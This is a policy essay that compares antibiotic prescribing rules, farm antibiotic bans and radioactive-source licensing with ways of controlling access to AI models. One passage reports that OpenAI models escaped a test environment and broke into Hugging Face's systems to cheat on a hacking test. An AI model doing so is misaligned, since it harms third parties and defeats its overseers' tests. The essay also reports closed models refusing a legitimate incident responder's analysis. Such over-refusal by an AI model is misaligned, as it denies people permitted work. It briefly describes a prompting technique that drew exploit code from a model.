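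Renting already removes most of the hardware barrier. A server with eight data-centre chips can hold the trillion-weight model and costs $16 an hour to rent, at $2 per chip per hour. Many companies also run open-weight models for customers and charge by the amount of text. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its long simulated attacks costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested.

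At these prices, the need for hardware limits how often people can misuse a model more than whether they can misuse it at all. A criminal who wanted to make a million such attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would need about $1.2 million and many chips, which might attract attention. Someone who needed only one attempt to succeed could make a hundred for $119.

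## Requiring a gatekeeper between the product and its user

A government that cannot cap the supply of a product can still require each user to get permission. Britain did this in 1947 with the Penicillin Act, which barred sales of penicillin to the public unless a doctor, dentist or vet had prescribed it.

British law already restricted poisons, and critics reasonably objected that penicillin was not one. It is among the least toxic drugs in medicine, and few buyers without an allergy would have harmed themselves by taking it needlessly. The case for the Act rested on harm to others, because careless use would breed resistant bacteria that other people could catch. This makes it harder for a doctor to refuse penicillin to someone with a cold than to refuse a sedative that could hurt the patient, because the doctor has to disappoint the patient mainly to protect strangers.

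A gatekeeper is a person or firm that must approve a user's access to a product. A gatekeeper's usefulness depends on what it knows about the user, whether its refusal has any effect, and what it earns by approving. A doctor can examine a patient and order tests, but often can't tell a viral infection from a bacterial one in a short appointment. This is one reason so many American antibiotic prescriptions are inappropriate even though a professional approved every one. A doctor's refusal also achieves little if the patient can buy the same drug without a prescription, as people in much of the world still can.

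### Enforcing prescription rules in Latin America

Brazil and Mexico had long required prescriptions for antibiotics, but pharmacies ignored the rule. About 40 per cent of retail antibiotic sales in Mexico were made without a prescription. Both governments began to enforce the requirement in 2010. Mexico acted in August, after people had treated themselves with antibiotics during the 2009 flu pandemic and seen a doctor too late to treat life-threatening complications. Mexican pharmacies had to keep and register prescriptions, or their owners faced fines. Brazil followed in November, after deaths from resistant infections in hospitals.

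Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico*, measured the effect with an interrupted time series. This method fits one trend line to sales before a rule and another to sales after it, then measures the jump between the lines and any change in slope. The researchers also tracked sales of blood-pressure drugs, which the rule did not affect, to allow for general market growth. They counted sales in defined daily doses, a standard unit based on what an adult usually takes in a day.

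Retail sales fell immediately by 1.35 daily doses per 1,000 people per day in Brazil and by 1.17 in Mexico. For Brazil's population of about 200 million, that meant 270,000 fewer doses a day. But the underlying trends did not change significantly. Brazil's sales were rising both before and after the rule, and went from 5.7 daily doses per 1,000 people in early 2007 to 8.5 in mid-2012. Mexico's were falling both before and after, and went from 10.5 to 7.5. The rule's immediate effect was therefore similar in the two countries, although comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that it had failed in Brazil and succeeded in Mexico.

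A second study of Brazil, *The Impact of Restricting Over-the-Counter Sales of Antimicrobial Drugs* (Moura, Boszczowski and colleagues, 2015), found a larger effect. It estimated that sales through private pharmacies dropped by 1.87 daily doses per 1,000 people and then grew by 0.03 a month instead of 0.08. At the slower rate, sales would take about five years to return to their previous level. Sales through public clinics, which had always required a prescription, did not change, which supports the view that the rule caused the drop. The study used 60 monthly figures, compared with about 20 quarterly ones in the earlier study, so it could detect a smaller change in trend. However, it did not correct for the growth of the wider medicines market.

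Chile had enforced its rule earlier and with more effort. In 1999 its government combined inspections with a public campaign, and pharmacists helped design the scheme. *Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales* (Jacobs, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) covers 15 studies from ten countries, including Chile and two others in its region.

| Country | Start of enforcement | Coverage | Immediate change in daily doses per 1,000 people | Sales afterwards |
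|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1999 | All antibiotics | −5.56 | Rose again from 2003 |
| Colombia | 2005 | Capital city only | −1.00 | Continued to fall |
| Venezuela | 2006 | Three classes of antibiotic | None | Continued to rise |
| Mexico | 2010 | All antibiotics | −1.17 | Continued to fall |
| Brazil | 2010 | All antibiotics | −1.35 or −1.87 | Continued to rise |

After Chile's large drop, the government let the campaign lapse, and consumption rose from 7.57 daily doses per 1,000 people in 2003 to 9.91 in 2008. Jacobs and colleagues judge that enforcement probably works best when it combines several measures, involves everyone concerned and continues over time, though they call the evidence sparse.

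Pharmacies can obey a prescription rule without much effect on total antibiotic use. When researchers in Bosnia and Herzegovina posed as customers with a urinary infection, 58 per cent of pharmacies sold them antibiotics without a prescription in 2010, but only 18.5 per cent did in 2015. Yet the country's total antibiotic sales barely fell, from 17.6 to 16.8 daily doses per 1,000 people. The most likely explanation is that patients went to a doctor and got the drugs anyway.

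Lower sales also don't guarantee less resistance. At one Brazilian teaching hospital, resistance to most antibiotics kept rising in *E. coli*, a common cause of urinary infections, while local antibiotic sales fell. Results from one hospital can't establish a general pattern, but this was the only study in the review that measured resistance.

### People who cannot reach a doctor

Brazil's rule had uneven effects. Moura and colleagues found that sales fell by 19 per cent in the state capitals between 2010 and 2012 but rose by 0.8 per cent everywhere else. They suspect that inspectors visited small towns less often. Many of these towns also had too few doctors, so people went to the pharmacy for medical help.

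Lax enforcement in those places may have saved lives. Jacobs and colleagues note that rural and poor people often seek care first at a pharmacy or chemical shop. If the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, a strict prescription rule in practice keeps people from getting antibiotics, including some who have pneumonia.

One remedy is to let more people act as gatekeepers. Since January 2024, pharmacists in England have been able to supply antibiotics for a short list of common conditions, such as simple urinary infections in women, if the patient meets set criteria. This makes treatment easier to get without returning to open sale, but it also gives the decision to someone whose employer sells the drug.

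### What the gatekeeper earns

Mexican pharmacies responded to the 2010 rule by opening doctors' offices next door, where customers could get a prescription before returning to buy antibiotics. Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues report that market consultants had recommended the offices as a way "to avoid losses from antibiotics sales". Nobody had yet studied how these doctors prescribed, but the researchers thought the offices had probably replaced some of the lost sales.

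Evidence from Asia shows that doctors prescribe more antibiotics when they or their hospitals profit from the sale. Until 2000, South Korean doctors could sell the medicines they prescribed. After the government separated prescribing from selling, researchers led by Sylvia Park found that the share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics fell from about 81 to 73 per cent, while prescribing for bacterial illnesses hardly changed. In China, Janet Currie and colleagues sent healthy students to hospitals with a script describing mild cold symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics much less often when the student mentioned planning to buy any medicine elsewhere, because the hospital would then earn nothing from the sale.

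Vets face the same temptation. Danish vets used to make much of their income by selling drugs to farmers, so in the mid-1990s the government capped their profit on these sales at a small percentage. It also encouraged farmers to pay for regular advisory visits, which gave vets another source of income. The use of antibiotics to treat Danish farm animals fell by more than 40 per cent between 1994 and 1996. The profit cap was not the only cause, because Denmark restricted preventive prescribing at about the same time, and use later rose again. Still, the reform addressed vets' financial incentive to prescribe, which requiring their signature does not remove. American rules requiring a vet's approval for medicated feed have the same weakness.

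### Radioactive sources in hospitals and factories

Nuclear control also covers a hazard spread across many users. Tens of thousands of organisations around the world own sealed sources, which are small capsules of radioactive material. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, engineers to photograph the inside of welds, and oil companies to examine the rock around a well. None could produce a nuclear explosion, but a few minutes of close contact with the strongest can kill a person, and a terrorist could scatter the contents of one over a city.

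Regulators license the owners because they cannot station an inspector beside every capsule. An applicant must show that it has suitable shielding, secure storage and trained staff. A supplier is supposed to check the licence before shipping anything. Many countries also keep a registry of the most dangerous sources, and the owner must report each sale or transfer.

An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia showed the danger of not keeping track of a radioactive source after the licence is granted. A private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises in the mid-1980s and left a treatment machine in its old building without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987 two men broke in, took the part containing the source and sold it to a scrapyard. By then someone had pierced the capsule, which held about 93 grams of a caesium salt that glowed blue in the dark. The scrapyard's owner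 thought it was beautiful and shared it with relatives and friends, some of whom rubbed it on their skin. More than two weeks passed before a physicist identified the danger. Officials then screened about 112,000 people and found contamination on 249. Four people died within weeks, including a six-year-old girl.

The check before purchase can also fail. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company and in 28 days obtained a real licence for it to buy radioactive material. The company had no premises, and no official tried to visit it before the licence was issued. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and found suppliers willing to sell. The regulator tightened its checks on new applicants, but in 2022 the same office reported that it had used forged licences to get two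 suppliers to ship radioactive material.

Even so, two properties of a sealed radioactive source help a regulator recover from mistakes. Nobody can copy it, so an inventory check can show that one has been stolen, and it emits radiation that a detector can find. A downloaded AI model has neither property, but the operator of a closed model controls the only legitimate access to it.

### Account checks for closed models

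The operator of a closed model sees more of a customer's behaviour than a doctor sees of a patient's, because patients take their pills at home, but it often knows little about who the customer is. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that an ordinary sign-up gives Anthropic a completed form, an email address and an IP address, which indicates roughly where a computer is. A user can easily disguise that location with a commercial service that reroutes the connection.

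AI developers have started to ask for more proof of identity. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify an official identity document before using its advanced models through an API, a connection that lets software send requests directly. *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI accepts only physical documents and lets each one verify a single organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government identification and sometimes a selfie.

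An operator can learn who a customer is from an identity check, but not what the customer intends. When someone asks a model to look for security flaws in a program, the request is the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, and checking a passport does little to tell them apart. Identity checks can still deter people who don't want their name on record, and they make bans harder to evade. But criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to pass the check.

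Checks can also produce arbitrary results. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since 12 November 2026 its published policy has also excluded companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in unsupported regions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from users who had verified their identity with Chinese passports. Some said Anthropic had closed their accounts, while others said they could still use Claude.

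### Vetted access to stronger abilities

Anthropic combined open access with stricter vetting when it released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* counts about 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries and mentions plans to admit verified researchers in biology and cyber defence. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions in September.

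Pharmacies have a similar arrangement, with mild painkillers on the open shelf and morphine behind the counter. The arrangement suits a hazard that could let a single user cause a catastrophe, because the operator can investigate 200 organisations far more thoroughly than hundreds of millions of people. The benefit is smaller than this comparison implies, since a large partner may have thousands of employees, and one careless or dishonest employee is enough to cause a catastrophe. An operator that relies on paperwork could also be fooled by an invented company, as the American regulator was.

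Everyone outside the vetted group depends on the public version's protections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, a trick that gets past the classifiers is more likely to unlock something harmless than something dangerous. The extra blocking burdens programmers whose ordinary work looks suspicious, much as a cautious prescribing rule burdens patients who really are ill.

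Like a Danish vet before the 1990s reform, the operator earns more by granting access than by refusing it. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sent to either model and $50 for every million it produced. But a vet who refused antibiotics to every farmer who did not need them would have lost much of the business, whereas an AI company loses little revenue by turning away a few dangerous customers and avoids a scandal by doing so. The incentive to refuse is weaker where misuse is common and profitable and each instance does only slight harm. South Korea separated doctors' prescribing decisions from the income medicines brought them, but no government has yet done the same for AI companies' decisions to admit customers.

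### Resale of access

A customer who has passed the checks can give access to people who have not. OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software. But some resale is legitimate. Many companies build a product on top of a model, and others run "routers" that offer dozens of models through one account. The model's developer then deals with that company and may know nothing about the person who typed the request.

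On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began reviewing resellers that give users direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that approved partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This makes the reseller a second gatekeeper, like a pharmacist who is legally required to see a prescription. But the reseller makes money on every request, so OpenAI will need to check that it does refuse some users.

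### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government tried to make the company a different kind of gatekeeper. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

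The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Officials had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing special. When it repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. But according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, officials believed they had proof of a security risk and described export controls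 as "a last resort" after hours of argument with the company.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers the same day. OpenAI did so at the administration's request, but objected to making it the long-term default. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly confirmed (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier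 access to future models for testing.

Like OpenAI's withdrawal of its faulty GPT-4o update, the shutdown showed how much control a company has over a closed model. But the gatekeeper could not apply the test officials had chosen, because it depended on citizenship and residence, which Anthropic did not record. A doctor, by contrast, can examine the condition that a prescription depends on. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that even a passport check at sign-up would miss the many people who reach a model through a company's internal tools or an automated agent.

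Nationality is also a poor indicator of whether a user is dangerous. The directive would have stopped a Canadian hospital from fixing its software while allowing an American criminal to attack it. The R Street Institute also observes that the directive did not stop an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

Its legal basis was uncertain too. American export law covers the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not easily fit that definition, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. According to Mayer Brown, the department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department the power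 to control remote access, and this suggests that the department did not already have it.

The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. If enough access lets someone reproduce much of a model, giving access starts to look like transferring the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that export rules do not treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

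Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends letters of this kind to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters normally name particular buyers, so a seller can check whether a customer is one of them, but a requirement that covers every foreigner in the world gives the seller no list of names to check.

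### Gatekeepers for downloaded models

A gatekeeper quickly stops being useful once a model's weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta had checked its applicants, but one leaked copy was enough to let anyone bypass the checks.

Several kinds of firm still stand between a published model and most of the people who use it.

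| Gatekeeper | What it can check | How a user can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Site that hosts the weights | Who downloads a file, and where the model came from | Get a copy from another site or person |
| Firm that runs the model for customers | Identity, payment and every request | Rent a server and run the model there |
| Firm that rents out servers | Identity, payment and amount of computing | Rent in another country, or buy hardware |
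| Seller of chips | Buyer and quantity | Buy second-hand, or rent |

A hosting site such as Hugging Face, the largest library of open-weight models, can require users to log in and accept conditions before they download a file. It can also remove a model built for abuse, though it can do nothing about copies people already have. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, such a site controls the information it shows about a model's origin, the security checks it runs on files, and the access restrictions it enforces. These measures help keep people from downloading something dangerous by mistake. They also make an abusive model harder to find, which matters when the harm is cumulative and many users are only mildly determined.

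A firm that runs open-weight models for paying customers has much more power, because it sees their requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and can add filters they can't switch off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should look to firms that provide access to models instead of relying on export controls. This is sensible for the many users who want the cheapest and easiest service. But a strict provider loses customers to a lax one, and a user who wants no gatekeeper can rent a bare server for the $16 an hour calculated earlier.

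A company that rents out servers usually can't tell what a customer is doing without reading the customer's data, which hospitals and banks would not accept. It can, however, verify who is paying. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce dangerous models. A training run on thousands of chips is easy to notice, but someone running a finished model on eight chips for an afternoon is hard to distinguish from any other small business.

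### Where export controls could still apply

Export controls are most useful before a model's weights are published. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, handing over the weights of a closed model is probably a release of technology under existing American law, so the government could require a licence for that transfer more easily than for a conversation with the model. The Biden administration created a specific control on the most advanced weights in January 2025, but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

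Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. A developer may therefore need permission to send unpublished weights to one foreign company, but not to share them once they are available worldwide. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For unpublished American models, these include the servers that hold the weights and the accounts through which a rival could distil the models. OpenAI's agreement already forbids most customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, so the company could enforce this limit without a new law.

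An American licence requirement, like a rule on training, does not bind developers abroad. According to an article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, it is a fallacy that denying rivals access to American AI keeps the United States ahead.

Officials in Washington have also considered keeping Chinese models out. Another Lawfare article describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting them, and quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could drive the models off large American hosting services, where most businesses would look for them, but would do much less to stop a criminal with a copy on a private disk.

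Tech Policy Press falls between the two camps. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers, like the makers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release. That puts the decision at the last point when anyone can still refuse to release the model. In a separate article, Just Security warned that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, yet would do little about misuse inside the United States.

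## Banning uses and holding products in reserve

A doctor or an AI company acting as gatekeeper decides one case at a time. A government can instead ban a particular use for everyone, or ask doctors to reserve a product for cases where nothing else works. Antibiotic regulators have tried both. Their longest-running ban is on feeding antibiotics to healthy farm animals to make them grow faster.

### The end of growth promoters

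In the early 1950s, researchers found that chickens, pigs and cattle gained weight faster if they ate low doses of certain antibiotics for long periods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved medicated feeds in 1951, and Britain allowed them two years later. Weeks of low doses also give resistant gut bacteria a long advantage over the rest.

During the 1960s, British scientists traced drug-resistant *Salmonella* from calves to people. The government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann, which proposed in 1969 that farmers could keep using antibiotics that doctors rarely needed, but would need a vet's prescription for medically important ones such as penicillin and tetracyclines. Britain adopted the proposal in 1971. According to Nunan (2026), in *AMR Awareness Week*, Sweden was the first country to ban antibiotic growth promoters altogether, in 1986, and Iceland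 is probably the only one that never allowed them.

Denmark's experience exposed a flaw in Swann's distinction. Danish farmers fed pigs and poultry avoparcin, a growth promoter that doctors did not use. But avoparcin is chemically related to vancomycin, which hospitals kept for serious infections that other drugs could not treat. *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use* (Wallinga, Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in Danish animals that had never received vancomycin. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, and the European Union (EU) followed in 1997. The EU banned the use of medically important antibiotics for growth promotion in 1999 and of all others in 2006.

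Danish farmers responded to the avoparcin ban by using more of the other growth promoters. They stopped giving these to broiler chickens and older pigs only in 1998, under public pressure. In 2003, a panel convened by the WHO found that total antibiotic use on Danish farms had fallen by more than half and that the animals carried far fewer resistant bacteria. Costs rose by about 1 per cent for pig farmers and did not rise for poultry farmers, so farmers had gained very little from growth promoters.

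### The same drug under another name

In many other European countries, the 2006 ban did little to reduce total use. Nunan explains that farmers could still give antibiotics to whole herds to prevent disease, as long as a vet prescribed them, and that many did. The animals still lived in crowded and often dirty conditions. A low dose in the feed both speeds growth and suppresses infections that spread in such conditions, so a farmer could keep the same routine and change only the stated reason.

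The EU tried to close this gap in January 2022. Farmers there may no longer use antibiotics routinely, or to make up for poor hygiene and husbandry. Preventive use is legal only in exceptional cases, and generally only for individual animals. Nunan, who campaigns against overuse on farms, sees little evidence that countries apply these rules properly. Redacción Médica's *La resistencia antimicrobiana fuerza a restringir antibióticos en animales* (2026) reported that Spain's medicines agency had announced further restrictions from August 2026.

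The United States acted later and did less. In 2009, products labelled for both treatment and growth made up 72 per cent of American antibiotic sales for livestock. The FDA persuaded drug companies to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics, which made it illegal to feed these drugs to animals for growth from the start of 2017. Feed mills had been selling medicated feed over the counter and online, but now they needed a veterinary feed directive, an order in which a vet specifies the drug, dose, animals and length of treatment.

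However, the FDA left disease prevention on the labels as an approved use. It classes prevention as therapy even when no animal in the herd is sick, and Wallinga and colleagues report that the doses and durations are often the same, or nearly the same, as those farmers once used for growth. At least thirteen medically important antibiotics are approved for preventive use in feed with no clear time limit, and farmers who want to keep using them need only a vet's approval.

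The FDA also checks little of the paperwork. Vets, farmers and feed mills must keep feed directives for two years, but vets and farmers don't have to keep records of drugs they inject or put in drinking water. Between 2016 and 2018, the FDA inspected the records of 278 feed distributors, 21 farms, 14 vets and five businesses with more than one of these roles. It published no data on antibiotic use from these visits.

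Maryland found a better way to write the ban. Its 2017 law barred farmers from using medically important antibiotics "in a regular pattern", but the state's agriculture department proposed to interpret this so narrowly that it would have covered only uses that were already illegal. In 2019 the legislature clarified that farmers may not routinely dose animals at a certain season or age, such as weaning, and that a vet cannot justify preventive treatment by a risk normally present on the farm. An inspector can check much of this from the dates in a farm's records, without working out why the farmer wanted the drug.

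### The record in Europe and the United States

American sales suggest that substitution weakened the 2017 rules without cancelling them.

| Year | Medically important antibiotics sold for US food animals |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.7 million kg |
| 2015 (peak) | 9.7 million kg |
| 2016 | 8.4 million kg |
| 2017 | 5.6 million kg |
| 2020 | 6.0 million kg |
| 2024 | about 7.1 million kg |

Sales fell by a third in the year the rules took effect, so many farmers must have stopped some of their use instead of relabelling it. But the FDA reported that sales rose by 16 per cent in 2024, to 27 per cent below the 2015 peak. That was about a quarter above the 2017 low.

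CIDRAP News' *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year* gives competing explanations for the rise. Sales for chickens rose by almost 80 per cent, which the poultry industry blames on bacterial infections that followed outbreaks of a bird virus. Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, a campaign group, doubts that the virus could explain so large a rise, and blames preventive use and the lack of national targets. Chickens received only 4 per cent of the drugs in 2024, and account for about an eighth of the total increase. The virus also affects turkeys, but the industry's explanation does not apply to pigs and cattle, which received 84 per cent of the drugs.

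European antibiotic sales fell for much longer. Across 25 countries, sales per kilogram of livestock dropped by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2020. *What gets measures gets managed* (2025), from the European vets' federation FVE, reports a 50 per cent decline over 12 years of monitoring. In 2020, American farmers bought about 86 per cent more medically important antibiotics per kilogram of livestock than European farmers.

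The European decline has since stopped, at least for now. UEVP's *New data released on sales of veterinary antimicrobials* reports that sales for food animals rose by 5.1 per cent in 2024, from 43.8 to 46.1 milligrams per kilogram, with increases in 21 of 29 countries. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which collects the figures, suggested in *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* that the long decline "may be slowing down or reversing", but warned that stockpiling or disease outbreaks could have caused a temporary rise. The agency's next annual report, announced in December in *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026), also notes a recent increase.

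Sales figures are a poor test of a ban on one use because they do not show why farmers bought a drug, when they used it, or on how many animals. Companies sell some products for several species, so even the split between pigs and cattle is an estimate. FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) reports that total sales in Britain rose slightly while pig and poultry farmers cut their use.

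Total weight can also hide a shift towards drugs that matter more for treating people. A kilogram of a potent antibiotic treats more animals than a kilogram of a weak one. American sales of fluoroquinolones, which are critically important in human medicine, rose by 60 per cent between 2013 and 2020 while total antibiotic sales fell.

### Keeping some antibiotics for last

A reserve list sorts antibiotics into those doctors should try first and those they should hold back. The WHO introduced the best-known one in 2017 and called it AWaRe, after its three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve. Access antibiotics, such as amoxicillin, treat common infections and carry a relatively low risk of causing resistance. Watch antibiotics, such as ciprofloxacin, carry a higher risk, so doctors should use them for fewer conditions. Reserve antibiotics, such as colistin, are for infections that resist almost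 everything else. In 2024, governments at the United Nations agreed to aim for Access antibiotics to make up at least 70 per cent of human antibiotic use worldwide by 2030. The EU has its own targets for human use and resistance, and *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* found that it was missing most of them.

The EU has a parallel list for animals with four categories, from A ("avoid") to D ("prudence"). Vets should choose from category D first, and it accounted for about 65 per cent of EU antibiotic sales for food animals in 2023, according to EMA. EU law also reserves certain antibiotics for human infections and prohibits farmers from giving them to animals.

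Reserving a drug for human patients does little good if farmers use it freely. Doctors largely stopped using the antibiotic colistin because it can damage the kidneys, but returned to it as other drugs failed. Meanwhile, Chinese farmers were feeding thousands of tonnes of it to livestock each year. In 2015 researchers in China discovered a gene for colistin resistance that bacteria can pass to one another. The Chinese government banned colistin as a growth promoter in 2017. Yang Wang and colleagues found that production of colistin for feed had fallen by about 90 per cent, and that the share of pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* had dropped from 34 to 5 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that banning an antibiotic as a growth promoter can reduce resistance.

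A reserve list works only if most patients have another effective drug, so that holding one back harms few of them, and if the reserved drug stays effective for longer when doctors use it less. The drug's maker bears most of the cost because it can sell very little of the drug. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic against resistant infections in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

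### Telling a banned use of AI from a permitted one

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid customers to use their models for fraud, weapons development, child sexual abuse material and other such purposes. The operator of a closed model can enforce its policy, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than put the same prohibitions in a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

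Governments have also banned particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act has prohibited several since February 2025, including inferring employees' emotions at work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a set of amendments that would also ban "nudifier" systems, which make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent.

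The farm bans suggest that such rules work best when an enforcer can recognise the forbidden act without knowing what the person intended.

| Forbidden act | What an enforcer has to establish | Does a legal act look the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding avoparcin to pigs in the EU | Whether the feed contains the drug | No |
| Feeding tetracycline to pigs for growth | Why the farmer uses it | Yes, disease prevention |
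| Making a sexual image of a real person with AI | What the image shows, and whether the person agreed | Seldom |
| Breaking into a computer with AI | Whether the owner gave permission | Yes, security testing |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Whether the file is public, and how dangerous the model is | Yes, if the danger is in dispute |

Nudifiers are a fairly good target for a ban because the companies that sell them usually advertise what the software does, and the picture itself is most of the evidence. A ban could drive the services that are easiest to use out of app stores and search results, though it would not remove software that people already have on their own computers. Because the harm is cumulative, making those services harder to find would help many victims.

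Hacking is much harder to separate from legitimate work, as Hugging Face, the hosting site for open-weight models, found in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their protections switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. When Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse records of the attack, they blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the protections "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

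Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model helped Hugging Face work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

An attacker refused by a closed model can easily switch to an open-weight one. A refusal therefore deprives a determined attacker only of the closed model's lead over the best available alternative, which was four to seven months of progress in hacking ability in the AISI tests. Refusals are more effective against people who give up at the first obstacle, and they are most useful for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do.

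Operators could partly follow Maryland's example and judge the pattern of an account's requests. A customer who spends weeks looking for flaws in one company's software is probably doing security work, while one who probes hundreds of unrelated networks probably isn't. Judging the pattern takes more information than a single prompt contains, and the developer of a downloaded model never receives that information.

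### Withheld and staged models

AI companies can also hold back an entire model. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months and the complete weights in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. More recently, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

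A reserved antibiotic stays effective because few people use it, but AI models do not wear out with use. Holding a model back helps mainly by giving defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak projects have given leading security firms and researchers access to advanced models so they can find flaws in widely used software. In July 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren thinks AI tools probably found them, although nobody had confirmed it.

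The other condition for a reserve list, that most people can manage without the reserved product, holds better for AI. Most people who want help with an essay or a spreadsheet lose little if the model with the strongest hacking skills is unavailable, much as most patients with an ear infection do well on amoxicillin. The loss is greater for small companies and public bodies that need to defend their own networks but are not among the chosen partners.

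Developers of open-weight models can release them in stages too. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

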